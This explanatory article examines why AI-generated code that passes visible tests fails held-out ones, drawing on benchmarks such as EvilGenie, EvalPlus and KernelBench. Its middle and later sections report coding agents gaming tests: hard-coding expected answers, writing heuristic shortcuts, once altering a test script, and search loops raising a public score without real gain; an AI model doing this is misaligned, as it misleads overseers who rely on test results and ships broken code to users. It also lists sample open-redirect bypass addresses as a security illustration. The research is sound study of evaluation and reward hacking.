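# Why generated code that scores well on public tests fails on held-out ones

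## What a public test score measures and why it can mislead

In AI code generation, a language model writes computer programs, usually from a description in ordinary words. The programs range from ten-line functions to compilers of many thousand lines. Developers judge this code mainly by running it on test inputs and comparing each output with the right answer. That answer comes from a person or from a reference implementation, a trusted program whose behaviour defines the correct answer. A collection of such checks is a test suite, and the code's score is the share of checks it passes. When the aim is speed, the score also depends on how long the code takes to run. This is the case for a GPU kernel, a small program that performs one operation, such as a matrix product, on a graphics processor.

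People rely heavily on these scores because few read all the code. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) observe in *SpecBench*, a benchmark from Weco AI, that coding agents (language models that write, run and revise code with tools over many steps) now produce more code than any developer can review. Oversight then depends on automated tests. But code that passes them can still fail once someone installs it, for reasons the tests could not reveal.

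### Tests that grade code and tests that choose it

The tests used to grade code often shape it too. A developer who asks a model for a thousand versions of a function will keep one that passes. A coding agent reads the failing tests and edits the code until they pass. A search loop is a program that automates the process by repeatedly asking a model for new candidates and keeping those that score best. Zhao and colleagues used three procedures of this general kind. AIDE grows a tree of candidates and extends the most promising one. Autoresearch follows a single chain of revisions and remembers the best version so far, while Linear returns the last version in its chain. Even with Linear, the tests shape the code because the agent sees the results at every step.

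The public evaluation set is the tests or scored inputs that the code's author, human or AI, can see or be scored on while writing the code. The score on this set is a proxy, a measurement that stands in for the true objective, which is what the user wants. An evaluator needs held-out tests to find out how good the proxy is. These test the same program, but the author never sees them and their results never guide the writing.

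Hidden tasks, unlike held-out tests, are whole problems that evaluators keep from the model and its developers. If the assignment is to write a sorting function, the held-out tests are more lists for it to sort, while a hidden task might be to write a date parser. A good score on hidden tasks helps a buyer choose a model, but it is no evidence that a particular sorting function is fit to install. Zhao and colleagues draw this distinction between their benchmark, which has two test suites for each task, and SWE-Bench Pro, a set of repository repairs whose splits contain different tasks.

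Private tests also become less secret with use, because every reported score reveals a little about what they contain. The organisers of the ARC Prize, a contest built on abstract puzzles, keep 100 tasks private, but by 2024 they had reported about 10,000 scores on those tasks, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026).

The gap is the public score minus the held-out score. The term implies nothing about cause or intent, since the subtraction cannot distinguish cheating from an ordinary bug. Much of the literature uses a stronger term, "reward hacking", which means raising the proxy without serving the true objective. Some authors apply it to any gap. Zhao and colleagues, for example, subtract the held-out pass rate from the visible one, call the result the "reward hacking gap", and treat a positive value as a sign that the agent gamed the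 proxy. Their own case studies do not fit that interpretation well. In one, an agent built the features of a database separately and they failed to work together, a failure that the researchers themselves describe as not deliberate.

### A sorting function that passes everything

Suppose a model writes a sorting function, and the public test set is sixty lists of eight random integers each. The function sorts all sixty correctly, but it can still fail in two different ways when people use it.

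One reason a public test score can mislead is distribution shift, a difference between the inputs or settings used in testing and those met in use. For example, the users of a sorting function might sort lists of 100,000 entries that take only a handful of values, such as yes-or-no answers to a survey. Such lists can make a normally fast sorting method very slow. Quicksort, the method behind many library sorts, picks one item as a pivot, moves smaller items to one side of it and larger items to the other, then repeats the process on each side. It is fast when the two sides are of similar size. In *Engineering a Sort Function*, Bentley and McIlroy (1993) traced a slow case in a version written at Berkeley in 1983 to a scan that ran past items equal to the pivot, which made lists with many duplicates split very unevenly.

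Short tests would never catch this slowdown. If all the items are equal and each pass strips off only one of them, a list of n items needs about n²/2 comparisons. Eight items need 28, too few to cause a measurable delay. A list of 100,000 items needs about five billion, while even splits would need fewer than two million. The output is still correct, but it may take longer than the user is willing to wait.

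Bentley and McIlroy looked at a dozen Unix libraries and could easily drive every sort they found into the same quadratic slowdown. Their own library's sort had been in use for almost two decades when, in the summer of 1991, two colleagues noticed that it was taking hours on a job that should have taken a few minutes. The colleagues' data had a different unlucky pattern, in which the values rose steadily and then fell.

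(Research on code models also uses "distribution shift" for something else. *CodeS* (2022), a benchmark dataset, applies the term to changes in the programs that a model reads, such as a new programmer or a later time period. Here it refers to the inputs and settings of the generated program.)

The other kind of failure is semantic incompatibility, where the code's behavior, including its interfaces, precision, side effects and errors, doesn't match what the surrounding system relies on. For example, a mail program might sort messages by date and then by sender, relying on each sender's messages to stay in date order. This requires a stable sort, which keeps equal items in their original order. The sixty lists of integers can't be used to check whether the function is stable, because swapping two equal integers doesn't change the output.

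In October 2023, Zanella (2023) replaced a stable merge sort with an unstable method in *stdlib*, the general-purpose part of the widely used GNU C Library. Eleven weeks later, Zanella (2024) restored the merge sort. Neither the C standard nor the POSIX standard for operating systems requires stability, but "multiple programs expect it", according to the note on the change. Zanella called the episode an instance of Hyrum's law, the rule of thumb that once a program has enough users, someone will depend on each of its observable behaviors. Code can therefore meet its written specification and still be incompatible with the system around it. A test suite derived from the specification alone will miss such incompatibilities.

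The two causes can also occur together. V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, used to sort lists of fewer than ten items with insertion sort, which is stable, and longer lists with an unstable Quicksort. Version 7.0 made sorting stable for lists of any length. *Array.prototype.sort stability*, on mathiasbynens.be, records that Microsoft's Chakra engine had a similar switch at 512 items. A tester who thought to check stability, but only on short lists, would have found nothing wrong with either engine.

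The pairing of these two ideas comes from the introduction to *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026), a workshop paper from Weco AI that Zhao and colleagues reprint in Appendix E of *SpecBench*. The paper found that most of the GPU-kernel optimisations in its experiments raised the visible score without a real gain. It says that performance in practice depends on "robustness to distribution shift, semantic compatibility, and end-to-end composition effects". It doesn't define these terms, so the definitions above are working definitions, but they fit the examples in the same introduction. An edit that specialises code to a narrow set of array shapes is exposed to distribution shift, and an edit that changes a global precision setting can disrupt other code that relied on the old setting.

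Composition, the remaining item on their list, means combining parts that developers tested separately. Under these working definitions, it mostly causes failures through the other two causes, because one part may pass another an input that no test contained or break an assumption the other depends on. Composition also shrinks the speed gain from improving a single part. If sorting takes 4% of a program's running time, even an infinitely fast sort saves only 4%.

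### Splitting the gap into three parts

A little bookkeeping keeps the causes apart. The table follows the sorting function through four scores, with invented numbers.

| Score | Inputs | Setting | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | the public tests | function on its own | 100% |
| I | fresh inputs drawn the same way | function on its own | 97% |
| S | inputs met in use | function on its own | 85% |
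| U | inputs met in use | function installed in the system | 70% |

The total loss then divides as follows:

P − U = (P − I) + (I − S) + (S − U)

In the example, the 30-point gap between P and U has three parts. P − I is 3 points and includes the selection effect, the part of a public score gained by using the same tests to choose among many candidates. I − S is the 12 points lost to distribution shift, and S − U is the 15 points lost to incompatibility.

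This equation is only a teaching device, because I and S cancel and it holds whatever the numbers are. Any of the terms can be negative, and P − I also includes luck in which tests were drawn, which averages out to zero if nobody chose the code by its score. How the loss is divided among the terms also depends on the order of the steps. For example, V8's old sort kept equal items in their original order only on short lists. If an evaluator switches to long lists and then installs the function, the whole loss counts as incompatibility, because a check of the function on its own tests only whether the values are sorted. If the evaluator installs the function before switching to long lists, the same loss counts as shift.

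The identity is mainly useful for interpreting other people's results. A published gap is the public score minus a held-out score, which might be I, S or U depending on how the evaluators built the held-out part. Two gaps of 20 points may therefore measure entirely different things.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) used a similar division for image recognition. They split the difference in error between an old test set and a new one into an adaptivity gap, which corresponds to selection, a distribution gap, which corresponds to shift, and a remainder due to random sampling of the new set. Their division has no counterpart to S − U because they scored the classifiers in isolation, not as part of a larger system.

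### How much sixty passes can establish

Sixty is a realistic number of tests: the visible suites in *SpecBench* average 59 per task. What does a clean run of sixty establish? Suppose the function fails on a fraction f of inputs drawn like the tests. It then passes n independent tests with probability (1 − f)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for f gives

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

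A function that fails more than 4.9% of the time has less than a one-in-twenty chance of passing all 60 tests. If a function does pass all 60, an evaluator can therefore state with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 5%.

Stronger assurances quickly require many more tests. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, uses the same formula and lists 29, 299 and 2,995 trials without a failure as the requirements for bounds of 10%, 1% and 0.1%. For a bound of one failure in a billion runs, *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives a requirement of about three billion runs. Both require the tests to come from the same distribution as the inputs in operation. The bound also assumes that the program was in its final form before its test results could influence anything.

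That last condition fails as soon as a developer uses the tests to help choose the code. Suppose a developer has a thousand candidate functions that each fail on 10% of inputs and, for simplicity, that they fail independently. Each candidate has a 0.18% chance of passing all sixty tests (0.9^60), but there is an 83% chance that at least one of the thousand will. A developer who keeps that one sees a perfect score and would infer from the formula that its failure rate is below 5%, when the true rate is 10%.

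The bound can be corrected if all the candidates were complete before anyone ran the tests. Dividing the permitted 5% risk of error among the thousand candidates raises the bound from 4.9% to 15.2%, and the corrected bound holds even if the candidates make the same mistakes. The correction does not apply to an agent that reads the test results and rewrites its code in response.

The selection effect is smaller when candidates make the same mistakes. *Winning by Peeking* (2026), a study of software that builds machine-learning models automatically, explains that when every candidate faces the same test cases, luck they all share cannot favour one over another, so a candidate can win by luck only where their results differ. A thousand near-copies from one language model may behave like a much smaller number of independent attempts.

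Selecting changes by their measured scores can make a harmful change look like an improvement. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a single proposed change that makes a program worse by some amount e, when the measurement has random error with a standard deviation of e. The loop accepts the change only if it appears to help, which happens about 16% of the time. In those cases, the measurement overstates the change by 1.53e on average, so the log shows an improvement of about half of e instead of a loss of e. The distortion can be modest on public leaderboards. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) puts it at 0.9 percentage points for one top score and corrects that score to 78.3%.

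The bound fails under distribution shift, and no adjustment to the formula can fix this. Suppose the sorting function fails only on long lists with many duplicates, which make up 0.1% of the inputs that tests are drawn from and 20% of the inputs in actual use. The chance that sixty tests include no such list is 0.999^60, or 94%. The 5% bound still holds for inputs drawn like the tests, on which the function fails 0.1% of the time, but users see it fail 20% of the time. An evaluator would need only 14 tests drawn from actual use for a 95% chance of finding the fault, compared with 2,995 drawn from the original source.

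Software engineers knew that test results could mislead long before language models wrote code. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued that test cases must be statistically representative of the inputs a program receives in operation. They also argued that a program's reliability is specific to the environment it runs in, and that nobody at the time had a way to predict its reliability in one environment from tests in another.

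Running more tests doesn't help with incompatibility. A check that compares lists of integers will pass an unstable sort however many times it runs. The evaluator has to change what the test checks, for instance by sorting labeled records and comparing the order of the labels.

### What happened when researchers drew fresh test sets

Machine-learning researchers worried about overused test sets long before coding agents existed. By 2019 they had spent about a decade tuning image classifiers on two benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and it seemed likely that many of the reported gains were selection effects. To find out, Recht and colleagues built new test sets of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, using the original image sources and following the original labelling instructions as closely as they could.

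Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, a drop equal to about five years of progress by one of the usual measures. But the order of the models hardly changed, which counts against selection as the main cause. If the newer models had led because of tuning on the old test set, their lead should have shrunk on the new images. Instead it grew, with each point gained on the old set corresponding to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set.

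Recht and colleagues attributed the lower scores on their new test images to a subtle shift in the data. In a further experiment, they drew three ImageNet test sets from one pool of correctly labelled photographs, varying only how consistently human labellers had to agree that a picture showed its subject. Compared with the original set, average accuracy fell by 11.8 points on one version and 3.2 on another, and rose by 2.1 on the version with the clearest pictures. The selection rule, which most readers of a benchmark would never notice, therefore moved the score by about 14 points. The researchers could not rule out a selection effect that lowered all the models' scores equally, because their new images were not a random draw from the original collection.

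Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, generally splits each test set at random into a public part, which determines the rankings during the contest, and a private part, which decides the winner. With a random split, distribution shift does not contribute to the gap between the two scores, which leaves only P − I. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores across 120 competitions and found little sign of harm from reuse, even in contests with up to 35,000 submissions. Among the top tenth of submissions in the largest contests scored by accuracy, the two scores differed by about one point at most. Five of the 34 accuracy contests had larger differences. One of these did not use a random split, and the other four had either very small test sets or data from only seven people.

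Even a small inflation in scores can change the ranking of tools that perform about equally, though it would not reorder tools that differ by ten points. *Winning by Peeking* re-examined a comparison in which a tool named Orcetra had reported its best result out of many tries on the test data. On 78% of the datasets, Orcetra's score differed from its strongest rival's by less than the inflation expected from picking the best result this way.

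The reassuring part of this history probably does not carry over very far to generated code. Roelofs and colleagues suggested 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum size for a test set that has to withstand reuse, and a suite of sixty tests is far smaller. Kaggle contestants also learned only a total score from each submission, while a coding agent can often read the inputs and expected outputs of every public test. Recht and colleagues suggested that the effect may also have been mild because standard training methods produce a limited range of classifiers, few of which could fit the quirks of a particular test set. A model that writes code has no such limit, and can copy the expected answers straight into the program.

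## Contest problems with some of the tests held back

Programming contests are the simplest place to measure the gap between public and held-out test results. Each problem requires a short program that reads an input and prints an answer. Contestants see a description and a few worked examples, and an online judge then runs their program on a larger set of hidden tests. The judge accepts the program only if every answer is correct and arrives within a time limit. The program runs on its own, so there is almost no other code it could be incompatible with.

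The worked examples can be far easier than the hidden tests. *You Don't Need Public Tests to Generate Correct Code* (Silva and Perera, 2026) reproduces a problem where the program must count the whole numbers between l and r whose digits have a product divisible by their sum. The examples use the ranges 10 to 20 and 1 to 15, but r can be almost a billion. A program that checks the numbers one by one passes both examples instantly but may run out of time on the judge's largest ranges.

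### Holding back a random 30%

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026), a benchmark first released in November 2025, measured how often coding agents exploit the tests they can see. It used 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent contest problems, and held back a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. The agents did not know about the held-back tests. Each agent had ten minutes in a folder that held the problem, an empty solution file, the visible tests with their expected answers, and a script to run them. The agent could open and edit any of these files, so it could copy the answers into its program or rewrite the script.

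Nine problems were flawed because their tests rejected some correct answers or broke the problem's rules. The table covers the other 145, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Agent | Passed the visible tests | Passed the held-out tests too | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5) | 114 | 112 | 1.4 points |
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) | 70 | 64 | 4.1 points |
| Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 92 | 91 | 0.7 points |

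Nine programs account for these gaps. Four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case, and two had hard-coded test answers. The other three were what Gabor and colleagues call heuristic solutions, such as a program that solves small inputs properly and prints a fixed answer for large ones. They use "reward hacking" only for hard-coded answers and tampering with the tests, and count heuristics separately as misaligned behavior.

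On the 145 sound problems, Claude Code hard-coded answers in 2.1% of its programs and Codex in 0.7%. Gemini CLI never did, though it once altered the test script. Heuristics were much more common in Claude Code's work, at 20.7%. On the nine flawed problems, where a legitimate program may be unable to pass, the agents hard-coded answers 22% to 44% of the time.

The researchers also asked language models to read each finished program and judge whether it cheated. On the sound problems, GPT-5 caught every confirmed case and raised one false alarm. The held-out tests did worse, flagging the four honest programs and missing three of Claude Code's heuristics, which passed every test. They also did not detect programs that contained hard-coded answers but failed the visible tests. Gabor and colleagues concluded that held-out tests added very little to the judge. The comparison rests on only twelve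 confirmed cases, and people reviewed few of the programs that no method had flagged.

That conclusion applies to detecting cheating, not to checking whether a program works. A judge looking for cheating is right to clear an honest program that misses an unusual case, but the program will still give its user a wrong answer in that case. The four "false alarms" were therefore correct warnings for someone deciding whether to install the code.

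All three agents in the table use models that their makers have since replaced. The May 2026 revision of the benchmark added newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but assessed them only with an AI judge, so they have no held-out results. A later, related benchmark, *BAITBENCH* (2026), plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and gives its AI judges each program's public and held-out scores. The judges classed between 21% and 76% of runs as reward hacking, depending on the agent. Because the judges always had both scores, these rates do not show how much the held-out score affected their decisions.

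### What a random split can reveal

Suppose a problem has 30 tests and nine of them, chosen at random, are hidden. A program that only stores the 21 visible answers has no answers for the other nine, so it will almost certainly fail. Adding a heuristic improves its chances. If the program prints 0 for any input it hasn't stored, and 0 is right for 90% of inputs, it will pass all nine hidden tests about 39% of the time (0.9^9).

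An honest bug is harder to find this way. Suppose k of the 30 tests would expose it. The program passes the visible tests and fails a hidden one only if all k of them happen to be among the nine hidden tests:

- for k = 1, the chance is 9/30, or 30%
- for k = 2, it is (9/30) × (8/29), or about 8%
- for k = 3, it is about 2%

A bug that fails many tests will probably fail at least one visible test, and the agent can see that failure and fix it. A bug that passes every test in the original set will go undetected however the set is split. The bugs that only held-out tests catch are therefore usually ones that fail few tests. This fits the results in *EvilGenie*, where each honest program that passed the visible tests but failed the held-out ones failed exactly one of them.

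As in the Kaggle contests, a random split measures only P − I, so it exposes memorised answers well. But the visible and hidden tests come from the same original set, so any case its writer forgot is missing from both.

### Tests designed to break programs

The alternative is to build the held-out tests differently from the visible ones. An early example is EvalPlus, which Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, used to extend HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python tasks with an average of 9.6 tests each. It builds the new tests in four steps:

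1. ChatGPT sees a task's reference implementation and some existing inputs, and proposes about 30 new inputs meant to be difficult.
2. A program makes small changes to these inputs according to their type. It adds 1 to a number, for instance, or repeats an item in a list. It can then change the results again, and it produces up to 1,000 further inputs per task.
3. Hand-written checks, which cover 83 of the tasks, discard inputs that break the task's rules, such as a negative number where the task requires a positive one.
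4. The candidate program and the reference implementation both run on each remaining input, and any difference in their outputs counts as a failure.

The last step depends on correct reference solutions, but 18 of HumanEval's 164 were wrong. One of these, a date checker, rejected 31 December 1999 because its author had left out a pair of brackets. Liu and colleagues rewrote and tested all the reference solutions before using them.

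In one of their examples, the task was to return the common elements of two lists in sorted order. ChatGPT's program sorted them correctly and then converted the result to a set, a Python data type that doesn't preserve order. The standard Python interpreter places small whole numbers in a small set according to their remainder after division by 8, so 2, 3 and 4, the common elements in one of the original tests, happen to come out in order. The program passed every original test, so holding back a random selection of them would not have revealed the error. A new test with the elements 6, 8 and 1 revealed it, because 8 has remainder 0 and comes out first.

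The extended benchmark has an average of 764 tests per task. GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, as 20 of the 145 programs that passed the old tests (14%) failed the new ones. For ChatGPT the share was 13%. *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026) leaves HumanEval out of its evaluation because current models already score almost perfectly on it.

Which tests were used mattered more than how many. Liu and colleagues also made a reduced version with about 16 tests per task, chosen partly because they exposed wrong programs written by other models. GPT-4 scored 78.0% on it, close to its score on the full set. Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, where they used tests to select training data for a small model. Using tests that checked the code more thoroughly improved the trained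 model by about three points, while requiring solutions to pass more than two tests of the same kind made it worse.

*HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to contest problems, where a program can also fail by being too slow. Its dataset, HardTests, has 26,600 problems. For each one, a language model (GPT-4o) first writes ten small inputs directly. It then writes a program that generates 20 random inputs, which can be as large as the problem allows. If the answer falls into categories, such as yes or no, the model instead writes a generator for each category so that no answer dominates. Finally, it describes several flawed solutions, works out when each would fail or run too slowly, and writes a generator for each of those situations.

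A generated input may break the problem's rules, so the model also writes a program that checks inputs against them. Up to eight human solutions then run on the inputs that pass this check. If two solutions agree on more than 90% of the inputs, the inputs and the agreed answers become tests. About a quarter of the problems accept more than one correct output and need a special comparison function.

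On one problem from AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, the last group of inputs exposed a slow program that random tests miss. The task is to find the longest walk to the right that never goes uphill, given the heights of up to 100,000 squares in a row. A solution by a Qwen model tried every starting square and walked until the ground rose. With random heights, this takes fewer than two comparisons per start on average, so the program passes random tests of any size. If the heights fall steadily from left to right, every walk continues to the end of the row, and the program needs about five billion comparisons. It ran out of time on an input of this kind, which came from one of the generators aimed at flawed solutions.

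He and colleagues measured precision, the share of accepted programs that are correct. For the hardest problems and programs by the small model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, precision was 18% with the tests in TACO, an earlier dataset, and 56% with the new tests. For every 100 correct programs, TACO's tests accepted 90, which at 18% precision means they also accepted about 415 wrong ones. The new tests accepted 95 correct programs and about 75 wrong ones. They therefore rejected at least 340 of the 505 programs that TACO's tests had accepted, or 67%. The same calculation for GPT-4o's programs gives at least 19%.

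How much purpose-built tests help depends on the mistakes that a program's author tends to make. On problems of the second difficulty level, adding the inputs aimed at flawed solutions raised precision from 53% to 95% for programs written by the small Qwen model, but only from 84% to 85% for those written by people. Among wrong programs, 30% of those written by language models failed because they were too slow, compared with 15% of those written by people. Qwen2.5-Coder and GPT-4o are now old, and a stronger model may make fewer mistakes of this kind.

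More recently, Xie, Xie and colleagues asked five coding agents to write tests, rather than programs, for 106 AtCoder problems (*Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, August 2026). Each agent saw the problem and one correct solution, but none of the official tests or the submissions being checked. Codex, running GPT-5.4, exposed bugs in 589 (2.9%) of 20,375 human-written programs that AtCoder's hidden tests had accepted. Together, the five agents exposed bugs in 906 of the programs.

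Xie and colleagues also compared the agents' tests with random inputs, using up to 50 of each per problem. The official tests caught 93.6% of the logic errors in programs that AtCoder had rejected. Every agent's tests came within 1.7 percentage points of that, while random inputs fell 10.9 points short. The agents' tests are best used to supplement the official ones, which caught 1,136 faulty programs that Codex's tests missed.

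The study also shows that unchecked tests can be badly misleading. The researchers threw out the evidence against 1,094 programs, more than the 906 cases they confirmed, because every input that seemed to expose a bug broke the problem's rules. They withdrew another 125 of Codex's findings after a larger group of accepted solutions agreed with the suspect program.

People who write purpose-built tests look for rare inputs, so the failure rate on those tests is weak evidence of how often users will see a failure.

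### Debugging against easy examples

An agent that stops working once its program passes the visible tests can stop too soon if those tests are easy. CodeSIM, a debugging system for contest problems, runs its program on the public examples and accepts it once it passes them all. If one fails, the language model traces the program's steps on that example and attempts a repair. Silva and Perera use the term "overconfidence gap" for programs that pass the public examples but fail the private tests. On 37 hard LiveCodeBench problems, CodeSIM had a larger overconfidence gap than any other method they tried.

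Silva and Perera's own system, DryRUN, gets no examples and never runs its code. The language model revises its plan twice, writes a program, invents an input and traces the program's steps on it. It then rewrites the program, repeats the exercise with another input, and finishes with a general review. Silva and Perera compared the systems on 80 problems, and also tried single attempts with and without the public examples. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on the private tests.

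| Method | Public examples | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | yes | 40.8 | 60.4 |
| Single attempt | no | 46.3 | 62.9 |
| CodeSIM | yes | 64.2 | 74.6 |
| DryRUN | no | 67.5 | 69.6 |

Removing the examples did not hurt performance overall, though GPT-5-mini did worse without them on the easy problems. The two debugging systems perform about equally well, since each leads with one model and the differences are within the variation between runs. Silva and Perera suggest that CodeSIM's overconfidence cancels out its gains from real test results.

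The comparison can't isolate the effect of the examples, because the systems differ in other ways. On the hard problems with GPT-5-mini, planning alone raised the success rate from 28% to 49%, and the invented inputs added less than one percentage point. The versions without examples also had a newly written description of the input and output formats, which may have helped. Both models ran with minimal reasoning, so a current model using full reasoning might behave differently.

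A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean better code. With Gemini 3 Flash, CodeSIM had a larger overconfidence gap than DryRUN on hard problems but solved more of them (58% against 50%). This can happen because a program that fails the public examples doesn't add to the gap.

### Security tests split by type of attack

The choice of hidden tests is especially important for security, because attackers look for inputs that the developer forgot. In *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (August 2026), Liang, Gan and colleagues divided the tests for 31 Python tasks by the type of behavior or attack they covered. The hidden tests check the same security property as the visible ones, but may use a different encoding, separator or method of attack. For most tasks, they confirmed that a secure program passed all the tests and that a deliberately vulnerable one still worked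 but failed at least one security test.

The experiments used four Qwen models and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, all without extended reasoning. All five were weaker than the leading models of late 2026. The table covers four ways of using the visible tests, with 465 runs for each.

| What the model received | Passed all visible tests | Then failed a hidden test | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 213 | 12 | 5.6% |
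| Description and all visible tests | 389 | 73 | 18.8% |
| Description, then all failure reports | 360 | 49 | 13.6% |
| Description, then selected failure reports | 360 | 50 | 13.9% |

Showing the model all the visible tests at the start produced the most programs that passed every test, 316 compared with 201 when it saw only the description. It also produced the highest share of hidden failures, so a perfect score on the visible tests was a less reliable sign that a program was correct.

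Repaired programs also failed hidden tests more often. Runs with failure reports started from the same programs as the description-only runs, and left a program unchanged if it passed the visible tests at the first attempt. The selected reports brought another 147 programs up to a perfect visible score, but 38 of these (26%) failed a hidden test, compared with 5.6% of the programs that needed no repair. Part of the difference is probably because the programs that needed repair were for harder tasks. The study had only 31 tasks, too few to measure these effects precisely.

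The benchmark *CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) includes a task where a program must validate a web address supplied by a user before redirecting someone to it. One program passed every visible test for this task but failed three hidden groups of tests, which covered deep subdomains, user information and encoded separators.

To see how such a program can fail, suppose a site should redirect visitors only to pages on example.com, and the program checks that the address starts with "https://example.com". This is a known kind of unsafe check. It accepts the site's own pages and rejects an ordinary address on evil.org, so it would pass a simple set of visible tests. The following invented addresses also pass the check, but all of them lead to evil.org:

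- **Deep subdomain:** `https://example.com.login.evil.org`. The owner of a domain controls every name to the left of it, so this page belongs to evil.org.
- **User information:** `https://example.com@evil.org`. A browser treats the text before the @ sign as a username.
- **Encoded separator:** `https://example.com%2F@evil.org`. The code %2F stands for a slash. A program that decodes it too early will think that the site's name ends at example.com, while a browser still goes to evil.org.

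A secure program would parse the address by the same rules as the browser and compare the actual host name. The fault is a small case of semantic incompatibility, because the check and the browser get different destinations from the same address.

The repair loop runs the visible tests, sends any failures to the model and asks for a new version. It stops when every visible test passes, so it cannot fix a program that fails only hidden tests. In 55 runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, every first program passed the visible tests and the loop made no repairs, but five of the programs failed hidden tests. Raising the limit above two repairs would not have changed those five programs.

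A loop could keep revising anyway, as DryRUN does, and the model might notice the fault by rereading the task. But the code would get a perfect score on the visible tests both before and after the correction, so those tests could not show which version was better. Adding one of the three addresses to the visible tests would give the loop a failure to work on. The evaluator would then need a different kind of attack for the held-out set.

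## Programs improved over many rounds against a visible score

A repair loop for a contest problem stops once the program passes every visible test. When the score is instead a measurement such as a kernel's speed or a delivery route's length, there is no such stopping point, so the loop keeps trying changes until its budget runs out. Each round is another chance to find a change that improves the score without improving the program.

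*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, the workshop paper from Weco AI by Zhao and colleagues, reports that 73.8% of the optimisations on GPU kernels raised the public score without raising a private one. On contest problems such as scheduling and packing, the figure was 46.8%. The two figures measure different things, though, and some of the kernels counted in the larger one may have had nothing wrong with them.

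### Two benchmarks without a perfect score

*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) contains 250 pieces of code written with PyTorch, a software library for building AI models. The pieces range from single operations to complete models. For each piece, a language model writes a replacement that should run faster. The benchmark runs both versions on five random inputs, compares their outputs and measures how long each version takes. A speedup of 2× means that the replacement takes half as long.

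Each task fixes the size and number format of its inputs because the fastest kernel depends on both. The five inputs contain enough numbers to expose most arithmetic errors, but they all have the same shape, so they don't test how the kernel handles other shapes.

*ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 40 past problems from AtCoder's heuristic contests, where nobody knows the best possible answer. In one problem, the program must choose a set number of pickup and delivery requests from a large collection on a grid, then plan the shortest route it can, with two seconds of computing time per input. Human contestants refine their programs for about four hours in short contests and up to two weeks in long ones. They can practise on inputs from AtCoder's generator, but AtCoder ranks them on hidden inputs.

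Zhao and colleagues used 43 kernel tasks and ten of the contest problems. A kernel's public score was its speed when run alone. For the private score, they put the kernel into a whole model and measured how much data the model processed per second during training. On the contest problems, the public score came from a limited set of inputs and the private score from the full hidden suite. A run counted as reward hacking if it improved the public score but not the private one, or if its kernel failed to run inside the model.

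Three models from late 2025 wrote the code, using a tree search guided by the public score. Each model did three runs of 100 steps on each task. The table covers the plain version of the search. The table's last column is the improvement in the public score minus the improvement in the private score, both relative to the starting code. For example, a kernel that becomes twice as fast when timed alone but leaves training speed unchanged has a value of 1.

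| Benchmark | Model | Public gain only | Difference in improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% ± 0.8 | 0.77 ± 0.09 |
| KernelBench | GPT-5.1-Codex | 70.5% ± 4.1 | 0.96 ± 0.24 |
| KernelBench | Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% ± 3.1 | 0.70 ± 0.07 |
| ALE-Bench | Gemini 3 Pro | 43.3% ± 19.3 | 2.24 ± 2.10 |
| ALE-Bench | GPT-5.1-Codex | 55.7% ± 5.8 | 1.84 ± 1.18 |
| ALE-Bench | Claude Opus 4.5 | 33.3% ± 13.1 | 0.83 ± 0.08 |

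Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest rate on kernels and the lowest on contest problems, while GPT-5.1-Codex had the reverse, so the rate doesn't look like a fixed trait of a model. The ALE-Bench figures are rough because each model had only about 30 runs, three on each of ten tasks.

Longer searches widened the gap on kernels. The share of tasks with a public gain exceeded the share with a private gain by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 points after 100. Zhao and colleagues suggest that most of the real improvements come from the early steps and that later steps increasingly produce tricks.

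Some of this growth comes from how reward hacking is measured. A run can count as reward hacking only after it has made a public gain, and the best public score so far never falls, so more runs become eligible as the search continues. The figures fit the researchers' explanation, but they do not show that later steps made the kernels worse in training.

### Different causes on the two benchmarks

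On ALE-Bench, only the inputs change between the public and private scores. The program runs on its own under the same scoring rule both times, and the two sets of inputs appear much alike, judging by AtCoder's generator. The loss is therefore mainly P − I, the difference between scores on the public tests and on fresh inputs drawn the same way. Zhao and colleagues also describe it as overfitting to the public inputs.

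A search that improves nothing would also have a high "reward hacking" rate. Suppose it produces 100 route planners that are all as good as the starting program. On a small public set, the luckiest will typically score about 2.5 standard deviations better than average. On fresh inputs, that planner will do worse than the starting program about half the time, so the rate would be about 50%. The average rate for the plain search on ALE-Bench was 44.1%.

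Luck of this kind probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The public improvement exceeded the private one by 0.8 to 2.2 times the starting score, a large gap for inputs that are supposed to be similar. Two of the three averages are also very uncertain, so a few extreme runs may account for much of the difference.

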